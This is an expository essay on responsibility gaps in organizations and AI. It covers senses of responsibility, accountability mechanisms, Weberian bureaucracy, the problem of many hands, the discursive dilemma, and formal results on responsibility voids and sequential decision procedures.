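# Responsibility gaps in organizations and in artificial intelligence

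## What responsibility requires, and how organizations act through rules

A responsibility gap is a case in which blame seems called for but no person or group of people can fittingly bear all of it. Scholars of government and business describe such cases in large organizations, where so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems responsible for it. Since 2004, philosophers have argued that artificial intelligence creates the same kind of gap, because people may not be able to control or foresee well enough what an autonomous system does. Whether these are one problem or two depends partly on what "responsibility" means in each debate, and the word has several everyday meanings.

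### The senses of responsibility

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's list of senses of responsibility and keeps four: causal responsibility, role-responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility.

To be causally responsible for an outcome, an actor needs only to be a cause of it, not the main cause. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. For example, a lit match, dry straw and a draught may together be enough to start a barn fire. The straw and the draught would not be enough without the match, so the match is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the straw. Events and facts can be causes in this sense as well as people, so showing that someone caused an outcome does not establish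 that they were at fault.

Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. It mostly looks forward, to what the holder should do. A role can be badly designed, and Porter and colleagues give criteria for judging one: the duty is clearly stated, it fits the context, the holder has a realistic chance of performing it, and it doesn't conflict with the holder's other duties. An engineer whose task is to deliver on time, whether or not the product is safe, has a role that fails the criterion about conflicting duties.

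Moral responsibility concerns the relation between people and their actions that makes praise or blame fitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes it from duty, which people often confuse with it in ordinary speech. Someone who says that the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine means that it has an obligation to do so. The entry also distinguishes moral from causal responsibility. A person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but may not be morally responsible for it if they had no reason to expect it.

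Liability is a legal duty to compensate or suffer punishment, and the law can impose it without moral fault. Answerability is the duty to give reasons for what was done, whether or not blame follows.

Philosophers use the case of a parent and a teenager to distinguish these senses. Suppose that a fifteen-year-old, out of sight for ten minutes, kicks a football through the neighbour's greenhouse. The teenager caused the damage. The parent had a duty of supervision and performed it as well as any careful parent could. The neighbour can still reasonably expect the parent to explain what happened and what the family will do about it, so the parent is answerable. If local law makes parents pay for such damage, the parent is also liable. But the parent is not to blame, and the neighbour would be mistaken to resent the parent, who did nothing wrong.

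### Accountability as a relation

Accountability requires more than answerability, because someone must have the standing to demand an answer and act on it. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, by the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens (2010), gives the most useful definition for organizations. Bovens first separates it from a looser use, in which people call an official or agency "accountable" as praise, meaning open, fair or responsive. He calls this accountability as a virtue, and doubts that anyone can give it a single standard. He cites a survey of bills proposed in the US Congress from 2001 to 2006, which found that between 50 and 70 in each two-year term had "accountability" in the title, and that most of them rarely used the word again.

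In the narrower sense, accountability is a mechanism that relates an actor to a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organization. The forum can be a person, such as a superior, minister or journalist, or an institution, such as a parliament, court or audit office. The forum need not have appointed the actor or assigned its task, and courts usually have done neither.

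Bovens divides accountability into three stages. The actor informs the forum, the forum questions the actor and may challenge the information or the conduct, and the forum then passes judgment. Scholars disagree about whether accountability also requires sanctions. Bovens holds that the possibility of sanctions is essential, since it distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information, but he prefers the word "consequences", which need not be formal. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose formal sanctions but still obtain redress for people, and a minister's loss of reputation is a real consequence that no statute prescribes. Under this definition, an agency that publishes an annual report nobody can question has informed the public without being accountable to it.

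Either accountability or blame can therefore exist without the other. A minister may have to explain to parliament a failure that no minister could have prevented, and a person who is plainly to blame may not have to answer to any forum.

### The conditions of blame

Philosophers usually give two conditions for blaming someone for an action, control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes them as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. Both presuppose a third condition, moral agency, which consists of the general capacities that make someone a candidate for praise and blame. Normal adults may have these capacities, but on the usual view very young children and animals do not. Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems also lack moral agency, because such a system cannot choose not to act as it does.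 On their account, it can have tasks but no moral or legal duties.

On one standard view, control means that the agent could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged this in 1969 with a thought experiment. Black wants Jones to perform an action and is able to force him, but sees that Jones will do it anyway and never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted on his own. Critics reply that the case faces a dilemma. If Black reads a sign that already determines what Jones will do, people who think determinism rules out responsibility will not grant that Jones is responsible. If nothing determines what Jones will do, he may have had an alternative after all. The dispute matters for offices, where people often say that a colleague would have signed the paper if they had not. If Frankfurt is right, that fact alone does not excuse the person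 who signed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the knowledge that responsibility requires with the case of John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, breaking her arm. To be responsible, John might need to be aware of four things: what he is doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and his alternatives. If he thought the button was a light switch, he was not aware of what he was doing. Philosophers disagree about nearly every detail. Some require a conscious thought at the moment of acting. Others object that this would excuse a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. Responsibility probably does not require knowledge in the strict sense, since a poisoner who correctly believes a notorious liar's claim that a powder is arsenic is no less guilty for having weak evidence.

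John's ignorance may also be his own fault. Perhaps he threw away the operating booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button. Most philosophers hold that culpable ignorance does not excuse, or not completely. Some go further and argue that John is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he knew then that doing so was wrong. If he did not know, blaming him requires some still earlier fault. Applied consistently, this argument excuses many people whom common sense would blame. Its opponents stop the regress by denying that blame always requires awareness, and they judge John by what he could and should have noticed. The dispute matters a good deal for organizations, because an organization that divides its work also divides knowledge among its members.

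A person can escape blame through an excuse, a justification or an exemption. With an excuse, the act is still wrong, but the person is not to blame for it because they lacked control or knowledge. Cloos, in *Responsibility Beyond Belief*, gives the example of a gust of wind that blows a car door into a passer-by. With a justification, the act is not wrong. If John had started the treadmill to get Mary out of the path of a bullet, he would have had a good reason to make her fall. An exemption applies to agents who are not subject to blame at all, such as small children. Only excuses and exemptions can open a responsibility gap. If everyone involved was justified, there may be a victim to help, but there is no wrong for anyone to be responsible for.

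### Weber's bureaucracy

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) gave the classic account of how organizations assign these responsibilities. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) reports that his model appeared in *Economy and Society*, which his wife Marianne published after his death, in 1921 and 1922. The model is an ideal type, deliberately sharpened for comparison with real cases, and Weber did not expect to find it anywhere in pure form.

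In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber lists the features of bureaucracy. Officials carry out continuous functions under rules. Each office has set duties, the authority to perform them, and set limits on the compulsion it may use. Higher offices supervise lower ones, with a right of appeal from lower to higher. Superiors appoint officials for their technical training, pay them a salary and promote them along a career. Officials own neither their posts nor the equipment they use, and must account for how they use the equipment. They put decisions, orders and rules in writing, even when they discuss them orally. Weber found this pattern in hospitals, armies, political parties, the Catholic Church and large firms as well as in the state.

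In his essay on bureaucracy, reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, Weber explains that an agency with the power to regulate a matter by decree may do so only through general rules, not through a separate command for each case. He contrasts this with older forms of rule, which worked through privileges and favours. The official applies the same norm to everyone in the same situation, without hatred or affection. This protects people against arbitrary treatment, but it also means that much of the decision about a person is made before the official has heard of them.

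Weber thought bureaucracy made responsibility clear, which is nearly the opposite of what many people now think. He compared it with collegial bodies, which decide by vote or by agreement among equals. He granted that these weigh matters more thoroughly, but he thought they divide personal responsibility, and that in the larger ones it almost vanishes. In an organization with a single head, by contrast, he held that "it is perfectly clear without question where responsibility lies." The other features of bureaucracy support this claim, since the sphere of competence shows whose business a matter was, the file shows what that person decided, and the hierarchy shows who was supervising.

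The official and the head, however, carry different kinds of responsibility. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber said that a civil servant who thinks an order wrong should object but, if the superior insists, should carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. A political leader, by contrast, has an exclusive personal responsibility that he may not reject or pass on. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, read this as a bargain in which officials accept little discretion over how or whether a rule applies, and in return bear little or no blame for actions that comply with the rules. In a democracy, the chain of responsibility runs up to elected representatives.

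Weber's argument is strong on who should receive a complaint, but much weaker on whether that person meets the conditions of blame. Weber himself gave the main reason for doubt when he observed that the trained permanent official is more likely in the long run to get his way than the minister, who is not a specialist, and that bureaucracies add to this advantage by keeping official secrets. The person who carries the whole responsibility may then have less knowledge and less effective control than the subordinates who are relieved of it. Role-responsibility and accountability can therefore be clear even when it is uncertain who is to blame.

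### A benefits office, and a test for remedies

A hypothetical benefits office on Weber's pattern works under a regulation, drafted by a rule-writer in the ministry, that stops payments if the office has not received a claimant's annual review form within 28 days. A programmer writes software that stops payment on day 29 if the database shows no form. A manager, within limits that the ministry sets, allows the post room ten working days to scan incoming letters. One claimant's form arrives on day 20 but is still unscanned on day 29, when the software stops the payments. When the claimant telephones, a caseworker sees "no form received" on the screen, has no authority to restart a payment without a recorded form, and sends the standard letter about appeals. Months later, an auditor checks a sample of stopped payments against the database and reports that all of them followed the rule. The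 claimant has fallen behind with the rent. The stoppage was wrong under the office's own regulation, since the form arrived in time, yet the rule-writer, programmer, manager, caseworker and auditor all did what their jobs required.

Most senses of responsibility give a fairly definite result here. The rule-writer, the programmer and the manager each supplied a necessary element of the conditions that stopped the payment, and the caseworker and the auditor let the error stand. The office owes the claimant reasons and may also owe arrears. It is accountable to a tribunal if the tribunal can question it and order it to pay. Blame is harder to assign, because everyone has an excuse. The rule-writer and the programmer knew nothing about the post room, the manager did not know what the software did on day 29, the caseworker lacked control, and the auditor saw only the database. Some of these excuses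 may fail. If the manager should have asked what happens to a form that nobody has scanned yet, the ignorance was culpable and the manager is to blame.

Governments and organizations have devised remedies for such cases, including appeals, compensation without proof of fault, named responsible officers, compulsory records and outside inquiries. A remedy has transferred to AI only if lawmakers, developers or users of AI systems have adopted it for AI, beyond mentioning it in a law or company policy, and the condition that made it work in organizations still holds.

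An appeal helps a claimant only if the higher office can find out what happened and has the power to change the result. If an AI system replaces the caseworker and the reviewer receives its conclusion without any means of checking it, the claimant can still appeal, but the reviewer cannot find out what happened. Schmitz and Bryson argue that discipline works on officials because they value their rank, income and liberty, and so respond to penalties. Such penalties would have no effect on software, so discipline can work for AI systems only if it falls on people or organizations that have something to lose and enough control over the system to change what it does.

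## The problem of many hands

The five people in the benefits office all have excuses, and people in other large organizations offer similar ones. Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, examined these excuses in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). They arise from what he called the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute in different ways to a government's decisions, so it is hard to assign moral responsibility to any one of them.

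Thompson opened the argument, which he reprinted as *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), by criticizing other writers on political ethics for picturing the official as a solitary figure. When they discussed "dirty hands", the case of a leader who must do for the public good what would be wrong in private life, they imagined that leader gathering the facts and deciding alone, which few modern officials do.

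Responsibility also becomes harder to trace over time. In *Public Accountability*, Bovens (2005) describes how decisions pass through committees and across several desks before anyone carries them out. New members follow existing practices, or what they believe those practices to be, and add ideas of their own. They often leave before anyone has tried the ideas or seen them fail. As a result, an organization's conduct is often what Bovens calls an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

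### Two readings of the problem

Writers use the term for two different problems. One is a lack of information. Martin van Hees, in *Moral Responsibility and Mechanism Design*, assumes that some individuals are responsible for an outcome but that others cannot easily identify them, because evidence is missing or costs too much to gather. He therefore looks for a procedure that would reveal the truth. The benefits office would have this problem if nobody had recorded who gave the post room ten days to scan the mail.

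The other difficulty remains even when all the facts are known. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, defines it as a case where the collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome but none of the individuals can (quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). A thorough investigation might reveal this problem but would not solve it. The definition is demanding, since it is not met if even one member is responsible for the outcome, or if a collective cannot be responsible for anything.

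Van de Poel and Zwart have also defined the problem more loosely, as that of "attributing or allocating individual responsibility in collective settings" (quoted in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*). This definition covers both difficulties, as well as cases about future action, such as global warming, where people need to act together and nobody has settled who must do what.

Thompson says it is difficult "even in principle" to identify who is responsible, so he means more than that records are poor. But he also thinks people stop looking for responsible individuals too early. In his view, some individuals are usually responsible for something, though perhaps not for the whole outcome.

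### Why Thompson rejects the two usual answers

Governments usually respond to the problem as Weber did, with hierarchical responsibility, under which the person at the top answers for everything. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of anonymous student notes on the 1980 paper, Thompson objects that superiors have only imperfect control over their subordinates, so it is wrong to hold them morally responsible for whatever the subordinates do. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson adds that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, at least in politics, and that the announcement often ends the search for the people who made the mistakes. For example, if the minister apologized for the stopped payment, newspapers might lose interest before anyone looked into the post room's mistakes.

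Collective responsibility, at the other extreme, can mean that every member of an organization is responsible or that only the organization is. Thompson objects that this makes all members equally blameworthy or excuses them all, whatever each of them did. An official who protested against a bad policy would be judged the same way as the person who wrote it. Blaming the organization also does not spare individuals, because its members bear many of the consequences and particular officials have to carry out any reform.

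Thompson considers fines and other sanctions against organizations necessary, and thinks they can work whether or not an organization is a moral agent. But he objects to holding *only* the organization responsible. He argues that penalties give people little reason to behave better unless based on what those people could reasonably believe they were responsible for.

### The causal and volitional criteria

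Thompson (2017) sets out his alternative, personal responsibility, in most detail in *Designing Responsibility*. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as two criteria hold. The causal criterion is that the person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome. The volitional criterion is that the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. This second criterion corresponds roughly to the conditions of knowledge and control.

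Thompson starts from the usual test of causation, under which an act is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Many people's acts can meet this test, so singling out one cause as especially important also requires judging what others could expect of a person in that position. An oil executive may have contributed less to a disaster than the workers on the rig, but if the executive neglected a duty, an investigator can fairly name that neglect as one of the main causes.

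Whether an investigator can identify who is responsible also depends a good deal on how the investigator describes the outcome. Perhaps no individual caused "the environmental harm from the oil spill", but somebody probably did cause the crew to skip the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Thompson therefore asks investigators to be as exact about what people are responsible for as about who they are.

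The causal criterion only sets a threshold, whereas the volitional criterion allows for degrees, since people can know more or less and have more or less freedom to act. One official can be more responsible than another without anyone having to assign percentages the way a court might when it divides compensation.

### The excuses

"If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is more often true in organizations than in private life, because one official can usually replace another. Suppose that any of three clerks would have signed an unlawful order, and that Anna signed it. She points out that Ben would have signed if she had refused. Ben and Carla could each have given the same kind of excuse if they had signed. If the excuse is valid for Anna, it would be valid for whichever clerk signed, and no one would be responsible for the order.

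A sceptic might accept that conclusion. Anna cannot easily do so, because her excuse depends on Ben having been responsible if he had taken her place. Carla was ready to replace Ben, just as he was ready to replace Anna, so if he would have been responsible, Anna is too.

Under the ordinary causal test, Anna's signature would still not count as a cause, since the order would have gone out anyway. Thompson therefore modifies the test so that an act also counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. Without Ben and Carla, the order would have needed Anna's signature, so her signature counts as a cause. Frankfurt's case of Black and Jones supports a similar conclusion.

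Omissions make the case harder. In an example from *Being implicated* (2021), a beam pins a man to the floor during an earthquake. Three passers-by, unaware of one another, hear his cries and walk on. Any two of them could have saved him, but one alone could not. Each can truthfully say that her help would have made no difference, yet it seems fitting to feel indignation toward each of them over his death. All three count as causes under the test that Porter and colleagues take from legal theory, because any two refusals were enough to ensure his death and each refusal was a necessary part of such a pair.

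The excuse is stronger when the replacement would have done worse. Wikisum's notes give Thompson's example of Kurt Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep out a more harmful successor. Strictly, this is a justification rather than an excuse, because Gerstein would claim that staying was right.

Officials also say "it's not my job". According to Wikisum, Thompson accepts this excuse from someone whose office really is remote from the chain of causes. He does not automatically accept it from advisers who leave the final decision to others, since an adviser may have had great influence.

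Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Some executives arrange not to hear bad news so that they can later deny knowing it, and others fail to ask what their position requires them to ask. Thompson proposes that, to show negligence in a large organization, a critic need only show that an executive should have known that the kind of mistake that occurred was probable, not that the executive should have foreseen what a particular subordinate would do. An executive who rewards a drilling team for finishing quickly should expect someone to neglect safety, even without knowing who will skip which procedure.

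Whether a plea of ignorance succeeds depends largely on how broadly one defines the kind of mistake an executive should have foreseen. The plea would never succeed if it were enough to know that staff make mistakes, since every executive knows that, and it would nearly always succeed if the executive had to foresee every detail of the accident. Thompson's example suggests a middle course, in which the critic has to identify a feature of the organization, such as a bonus for speed, that made the mistake likely. He would also set a stricter standard where the possible harm matters more to society and where blame is likely to deter.

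"I had no choice" is rarely literally true. Officials who say it usually mean that they did not choose the options available to them. Thompson compares them to the sea captain in Aristotle's *Ethics*, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain does choose, and we can judge that choice, but only against the other options the captain had. Government regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they still had the authority to require the companies to spend more on safety.

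A common form of this excuse is that one was following orders from above. Weber's ideal civil servant, who objects to an order and then obeys it, would rely on this defense. Bovens reports that it has lost much of its legitimacy since the Nuremberg and Tokyo trials, first for soldiers and gradually for civil servants too.

### The five people in the benefits office

The manager has the weakest excuse. Ten working days are two weeks, so a form that arrives in the second half of the 28-day period may still be unscanned when the software runs. Anyone who sets a scanning time in an office with a 28-day deadline should expect late records to cause wrong decisions, even without knowing how the software works. The manager could say that the ministry limited the choices, perhaps by fixing the number of staff. That would excuse the delay if nothing faster was possible, but not the failure to warn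 anyone.

The programmer turned a rule about forms the office had *received* into a test for forms it had *recorded*. Another programmer might well have written the same code from the same instructions. That does not excuse the mistake, but it may indicate that the instructions were poor. Not knowing about the post room is a better excuse, though a weaker one if the programmer knew that claimants sent paper forms. A database always lags behind the post, so the programmer could then have asked how long the lag was.

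The rule-writer seems to bear little fault, because the regulation was correct and would have protected the claimant if the office had followed it. At most, the rule-writer should have expected offices to confuse receipt with recording and told them how to establish the date of receipt.

The caseworker could not restart the payment and is not to blame for failing to do so. But if the claimant said on the telephone that the form was sent in time, the caseworker could perhaps have asked the post room to look for it or told a supervisor. Any blame is only for not taking those steps. It makes no difference that every other caseworker would have sent the same standard letter.

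The auditor arrived months later and did not cause the stoppage, but may have caused the fault to continue, harming later claimants. Checking stopped payments against the database could not reveal an error in the database, and a competent auditor should know that records can be wrong.

So if at least the manager bears some responsibility for the stopped payment, the office doesn't meet the strict definition of van de Poel and his co-authors. Still, the faults are small and ordinary, and finding them took several pages of records and some argument.

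### Bovens's four models

A tribunal or parliament has to decide whom to call before it has done that work. Bovens distinguishes four models it can use.

Under corporate accountability, the forum holds the organization itself accountable as a legal body, so it does not have to identify individuals. Most Western countries allow this in civil, administrative and even criminal law, although in 2005 most European states exempted public bodies from criminal liability. However, the organization may not learn anything, because it tends to put its other objectives ahead of outside norms. The benefits office, for example, could pay the claimant's arrears without changing the scanning time. A penalty may also come too late or hurt innocent members, and the public treasury pays a public body's fine.

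Most public organizations officially use hierarchical accountability, in which the head answers to the outside world and subordinates answer to their superiors. Its strength is simplicity, since everyone knows whom to summon. But information reaches the top late or incomplete, and political leaders are outsiders in their own departments. Bovens notes that parliaments in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands have tended to hold ministers responsible only for what they personally knew about and could influence. By that standard, the minister in the benefits case would not be responsible for what happened in the post room.

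Under collective accountability, the forum may hold any member accountable for the conduct of the whole organization. This is quick but mostly unjust. Bovens gives the example of the frauds at Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, where it matters whether someone ordered the secret accounts, condoned them, or only processed data as a statistician. He thinks the model suits small bodies whose members decide as equals.

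Individual accountability, the usual model in the professions, judges each official by their own contribution. It is the fairest of the four models and the closest to Thompson's view of responsibility. It requires the forum to reconstruct who did what, and it assumes that officials have enough freedom to act on their own judgment, though hierarchy and pressure from colleagues may prevent this. Bovens therefore wants to combine it with protected ways to object or report wrongdoing.

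### Where individual responsibility runs out

Investigators sometimes choose not to identify the individuals responsible. The US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 stated in its 2004 report that it did not aim to assign individual blame. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". Thompson finds this choice understandable but harmful. The report describes failures in phrases such as "information was not shared", so a reader cannot tell who failed to share it or which office to change.

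Thompson also concedes that even the most determined inquiry would reach a limit. The explosion on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. In disasters of this size, the people who directly cause the harm are often no more culpable than their superiors, and sometimes less. Each of their superiors' errors is also slight compared with the damage. Thompson argues that the harm still exceeds the sum of what the individuals did, even after everyone has received the blame they deserve.

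Small faults can cause great harm outside organizations too. A driver who glances away for a second may kill a child, and people usually hold the driver responsible for the whole harm. In an organization, it is harder to find anyone who is responsible for all of it. Suppose the scanning delay had stopped payments to 5,000 claimants instead of one. The manager and the programmer would have made the same mistakes, with the same partial excuses, and probably neither would deserve 5,000 times the blame. Thompson proposes making named people responsible in advance for the organization's design, which could prevent the next failure but would not fill the gap in blame for this one.

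## Group decisions that no member supports, and whether an organization can be blamed

Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, argues that an organization can deserve blame in addition to any blame its members deserve, and that this would fill the gap Thompson describes. His main example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover in March 1987 with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The seaman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The captain had no light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, although captains in the same fleet had asked the company for one. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but a prosecution for manslaughter later failed.

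When sloppiness is that widespread, each employee can plead that colleagues worked the same way and that nobody had set up proper checks. The blame that individuals deserve may then add up to much less than the disaster seems to warrant. Pettit thinks the company should bear the rest. This makes sense only if a company can be an agent in its own right, with judgments that are not simply those of its members. Pettit uses a puzzle about voting to argue that it can.

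### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three employees run a firm together and must decide whether to take a pay cut to buy a safety device. They agree that the cut is right only if the danger is serious, the device would work and the staff can afford the loss. They vote on each question separately and adopt the cut if all three pass.

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the device work? | Can the staff afford it? | Own view of the pay cut |
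|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Employee B | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Employee C | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Result | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Adopted |

The firm adopts the pay cut although all three employees think it wrong. In a direct vote, they would have rejected it unanimously, but the firm would then have accepted every reason for the cut while rejecting the cut itself. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. To keep its decisions consistent with its stated reasons, a group sometimes has to adopt a view that none of its members holds. Pettit takes this as evidence that the group has judgments of its own.

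He also concludes that none of the employees is responsible for the pay cut, since they all opposed it. Researchers who study group decisions with formal methods call such a result a responsibility void.

Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, deny that there is a responsibility void here. On their account, a moral agent is responsible for an outcome if they contributed to causing it and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make them a contributor. For causation they use the same test as Porter and colleagues. Each question in the example passed by a single vote, so the firm needed all six "yes" votes. Each employee cast two of them, so all three contributed. Each could have made sure not to by voting "no" on every question, so all three are responsible.

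But to do that, employee A would have had to vote that the danger was not serious while believing that it was. Pettit does not count such strategic voting as a reasonable alternative, but Braham and van Hees do. They call Pettit's void "normative" because it exists only if a moral rule forbids people from voting against their beliefs.

Such a rule probably exists for some groups and not others. Employees deciding about their own pay can perhaps vote tactically without wronging anyone. An engineer on a panel that certifies whether a ship is safe should not give a false answer to influence what the company does next, so the void could be real in that case. Some critics of Pettit reply that members are responsible for a decision if they accepted the procedure that led to it, and that members who cannot support the result can protest or resign. This reply is good when members had a say in the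 procedure or could foresee where it might lead, but weaker when they simply answered a superior's questions.

### Voids and fragmentation

Voids can also arise without any vote. Braham and van Hees give the example of two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither could have made a meeting more likely by choosing differently, so neither is responsible for the failure. This void is harmless, but Braham and van Hees also cite an account of sharecropping in India in which a failure of coordination helps to keep people poor.

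Responsibility can also be fragmented, with different people responsible for different features of the same outcome. Suppose a hiring committee's votes are split equally between three candidates, Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Ben and Alice both study voting theory, while Charlie is an econometrician. A member who voted for Alice helped to produce the tie, and is responsible for the department's hiring a voting theorist, but not for its hiring a man. A member who voted for Charlie is responsible for its hiring a man, but not for its hiring a voting theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the outcome.

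This description fits the benefits office better than the description of a void does, because the manager and the programmer may each be responsible for a different part of the failure.

### Why avoiding both requires a dictator

Braham and van Hees prove that a group cannot be sure of avoiding both voids and fragmentation unless one person can dictate the outcome.

To state the result exactly, let X be the set of possible outcomes, of which there must be at least three. Each person *i* chooses a strategy *s*ᵢ, and a function π turns everyone's strategies into one outcome. A feature of the outcome is a set A of outcomes, containing at least one member of X but not all of them. "The department hires a man", for example, is the set {Ben, Charlie}. Person *i* is responsible for A if two conditions hold:

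1. Person *i* is a cause of A. That is, *i* belongs to some group T whose actual strategies guarantee an outcome in A whatever everyone else does, and the rest of T could not guarantee this without *i*. In symbols, π(*s*_T) ⊆ A, but π(*s*_{T−i}) ⊄ A.
2. Person *i* had a strategy *s*′ᵢ with a better chance of avoiding this. In symbols, ρᵢ(A | *s*′ᵢ) > ρᵢ(A | *s*ᵢ), where ρᵢ is the probability, given what *i* expects of the others, that *i* will not be a cause of A.

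A procedure is *complete* if it can never produce a void, so that every feature of every outcome has someone responsible for it. It is *uniform* if all the people who are responsible for anything in a given case are responsible for the same features. It is *dictatorial* if some person *i* has, for every outcome x in X, a strategy that produces x regardless of what the others do. The theorem is:

complete and uniform ⇒ dictatorial

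The proof assumes a procedure that is complete, meaning that every feature of the outcome has someone responsible for it, and uniform, meaning that everyone who is responsible for any feature is responsible for the same ones. Anyone responsible for one feature is therefore responsible for all of them. If a person did as much as possible to bring about x and the outcome is something else, that person is not responsible for the failure to get x, and so is not responsible for any feature of the outcome. So if everyone pushes for some outcome, only those who pushed for the actual one can be responsible for it. Braham and van Hees then show that if some people get the outcome they want while everyone else pushes for other outcomes, they must be able to force that outcome whatever the others do. By considering disagreements within such a group, they show that one member must be able to force the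 outcome alone. Two people cannot each have the power to force a different outcome, so the same person must be able to force every outcome.

A majority vote between two options can avoid both problems, as long as the voters think their votes might matter. For procedures with more options, the theorem shows only that some combination of choices leads to a void or to fragmentation, and such combinations may be rare.

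The theorem also gives some support to Weber's view that responsibility is clearest in an organization with a single head. But Braham and van Hees assume that everyone has the relevant knowledge, which the head of a bureaucracy often lacks.

Braham and van Hees reject dictatorship because it concentrates power and wastes what other people know. They also reject voids, which would excuse culpable managers after disasters like the Herald's. They therefore accept fragmentation, although it has drawbacks. It lets people who want to avoid blame argue endlessly about which features of an outcome matter most. It can also make people responsible for results they oppose. In the 2000 US presidential election, George W. Bush won Florida and New Hampshire, where Al Gore and Ralph Nader together received more votes than he did. Nader's supporters in those states could have reduced their chance of contributing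 to Bush's victory by voting for Gore. On this account they are responsible for his victory, though most of them were politically far from him.

### When a void is possible

Duijf and Van De Putte's *The problem of no hands* examines which voting procedures can produce voids. It considers procedures like the firm's, in which members vote on several criteria and a rule turns the results into a decision. If members may vote against their beliefs, the discursive dilemma never produces a void, whatever votes they cast. This result supports Braham and van Hees.

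The result extends to every procedure whose decision rule is monotonic, which means roughly that a "yes" on a criterion can never count against the proposal. The firm's rule is monotonic. A rule that pays a supplement to claimants who qualify under exactly one of two schemes is not monotonic, because a "yes" on the first scheme counts against a claimant who is also found to qualify under the second. Someone who wants to prevent the payment may then have no vote that is safe regardless of how the others vote. Duijf and Van De Putte show that voids are logically possible under some non-monotonic rules, even when strategic voting is acceptable. An organization can therefore start to avoid voids in its committees by checking whether any "yes" could count against the proposal.

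### Decisions taken in sequence

People in organizations often act one after another instead of voting at the same time. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) studies this case with a stricter test, under which someone is responsible for a bad outcome only if they could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. The paper attributes this idea to Frankfurt, but he stated the principle behind it in order to attack it.

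In their example, two factories on a river each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms would kill the fish. If both factories dump the pollutant at the same time, neither could have guaranteed the fish would live, so neither is responsible. In a second version, factory A decides first and factory B sees what A has done. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible, because B could have saved the fish. If A dumps, there is still a gap, because A could not have guaranteed the fish would live when B might have killed them anyway, and by B's turn it was too late to save them.

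However, A could have prevented the gap. If A had held back, B would have been responsible for any death of the fish. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A "second-order" responsible, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. They compare A to a conference chair who fails in a duty by never assigning anyone to review a paper, so that no reviewer is at fault.

With more agents, there can also be gaps at the second order and higher. But Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents each act once, in a fixed order, and know what the earlier ones did, then for any violation at least one of them is responsible at order *n* or lower.

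*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) examines how the order of decisions affects who is responsible. A dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles, must send a man and a woman in matching colours to an opening ceremony. If they choose their costumes independently and Ann matches neither man, nobody is responsible. If Ann chooses first, either man could match her, so both are responsible if neither does. If Ann chooses last, only she is responsible for a failure, because she can always match one of the men.

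A good order does not always exist. In many US states, a prisoner facing execution can receive clemency only if a clemency board agrees and the governor then agrees too. If the board refuses, then by the strict test nobody is responsible for an innocent prisoner's death, because the governor cannot overrule the board and the board could not have guaranteed that the prisoner would live. The board is second-order responsible, though, because by agreeing it would have left the decision, and the responsibility, to the governor.

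Jiang and Naumov also report a result by Naumov and Tao about procedures with several steps, in which everyone acts simultaneously at each step, knowing what happened in earlier steps. Such a procedure has no gaps exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every possible course of events reaches a point where one person can guarantee either result. This dictator can be a different person in different courses of events.

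Checking a large procedure for gaps is difficult, even when the order is fixed. Testing whether a procedure is free of gaps up to order *d* is a Π₂d₊₁-complete problem, which roughly means that it can require working through 2*d* + 1 alternating layers of "for every choice" and "there is some choice".

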